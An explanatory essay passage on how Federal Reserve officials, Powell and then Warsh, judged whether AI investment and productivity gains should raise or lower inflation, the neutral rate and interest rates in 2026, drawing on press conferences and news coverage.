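By March 2026, the AI investment boom that Powell had described at Stanford as still to come had arrived. At his press conference on March 18, Archie Hall asked whether higher productivity should reduce inflation and eventually interest rates. Powell urged caution, especially about generative AI. He said companies were "building data centers everywhere," which put pressure on the prices of their inputs and was probably pushing inflation up "at the margin." He said the construction was probably also raising the neutral rate in the near term.

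According to the Federal Reserve's transcript, Powell said AI could lower inflation over time by expanding potential output, but only if supply grew faster than demand. He said nobody could know in advance whether it would.

*Jerome Powell says you're right to blame data centers* (Roytburg, 2026) omits the words "at the margin" from its quotation of Powell. Its headline also applies his remark to household bills, although he was talking about the goods and services used in construction. The article separately cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that consumer electricity prices would rise 6% from 2026 to 2027, partly because of data centers. But core inflation was 3% in early 2026, and Powell attributed between half and three-quarters of a percentage point of that to tariffs and gave no figure for data centers.

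His remark mattered more for the neutral rate now that the policy rate was 3.5% to 3.75%, which Powell placed around the borderline between restrictive and not restrictive. Even a small rise in the neutral rate could change which side of that line policy was on. FOMC participants had just raised their median estimate of the longer-run policy rate from 3.0% to 3.1%, which KPMG (2026) attributed to higher productivity growth. The new estimate was half a percentage point higher than in March 2024, but still well below Summers's 4%.

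Unlike Powell, Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to succeed him, had argued that productivity gains from AI could justify lower interest rates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Under this reasoning, if AI lets firms produce more at lower cost, the Fed doesn't have to restrain growth to control inflation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the president wanted a chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind." KPMG reported that Warsh also expected AI to lower the neutral rate itself. That claim is harder to defend because faster growth normally raises the neutral rate, although AI could lower it if it shifted income from workers to investors who save more of it.

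Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee argued that the Fed's response to a productivity boom should depend on whether people expect it. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes his two cases. A surprise surge, as in 1995, raises supply before people spend more, which leaves room for lower rates. When everyone expects the surge to continue, as in 1999, households and firms spend the gains before they arrive, and the Fed may need higher rates. AI looks closer to the second case. Powell had said in April 2024 that "everyone sees that" it should raise productivity.

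Other officials and economists also doubted that AI justified cuts:

- Fed governor Michael Barr concluded that the evidence so far did not support lower rates, and Lisa Cook suggested that AI investment could raise the neutral rate in the short term, according to Continuum Economics.
- Several policymakers cautioned that the 1990s had also benefited from globalization, including China's economic opening, as reported by Yung, in *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*.
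- Furman (2026), in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, called the case for cuts a "seductive reading" of the Fed's history. He agreed that Greenspan had spotted the boom early but disputed the rest of the story.
- Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that treating AI as certain to reduce inflation could lead to premature cuts.

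At first, the data did little to support Warsh's view. Unit labor costs, where the benefit should appear, rose 2.8% in the final quarter of 2025, according to Charles Schwab. One quarter is weak evidence, but that increase is too fast to fit comfortably with a 2% inflation goal.

The FOMC made its first rate change under Warsh on September 16, 2026, raising the policy rate by a quarter of a point (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). AI was at most part of the reason. *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (CBS News, 2026) linked the decision to the difficulty of controlling inflation during the Iran war. In October the committee held the rate at 3.75% to 4%. Warsh said that productivity growth was strong and that high-tech investment was leading a surge in business spending, but that inflation was too high (Federal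 Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*).

By then Warsh had himself linked the surge in AI investment to inflation, in Bangkok on October 16, according to *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026). *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) described his view of AI as a long-run bet at a time when the technology was adding to inflation.

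Warsh did not mention inflation in his speech on AI in San Francisco on November 16, although many of his colleagues blamed data centers for faster price increases. According to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026), new figures showing that inflation accelerated in October led many of them to signal support for further rate increases, possibly as soon as December.
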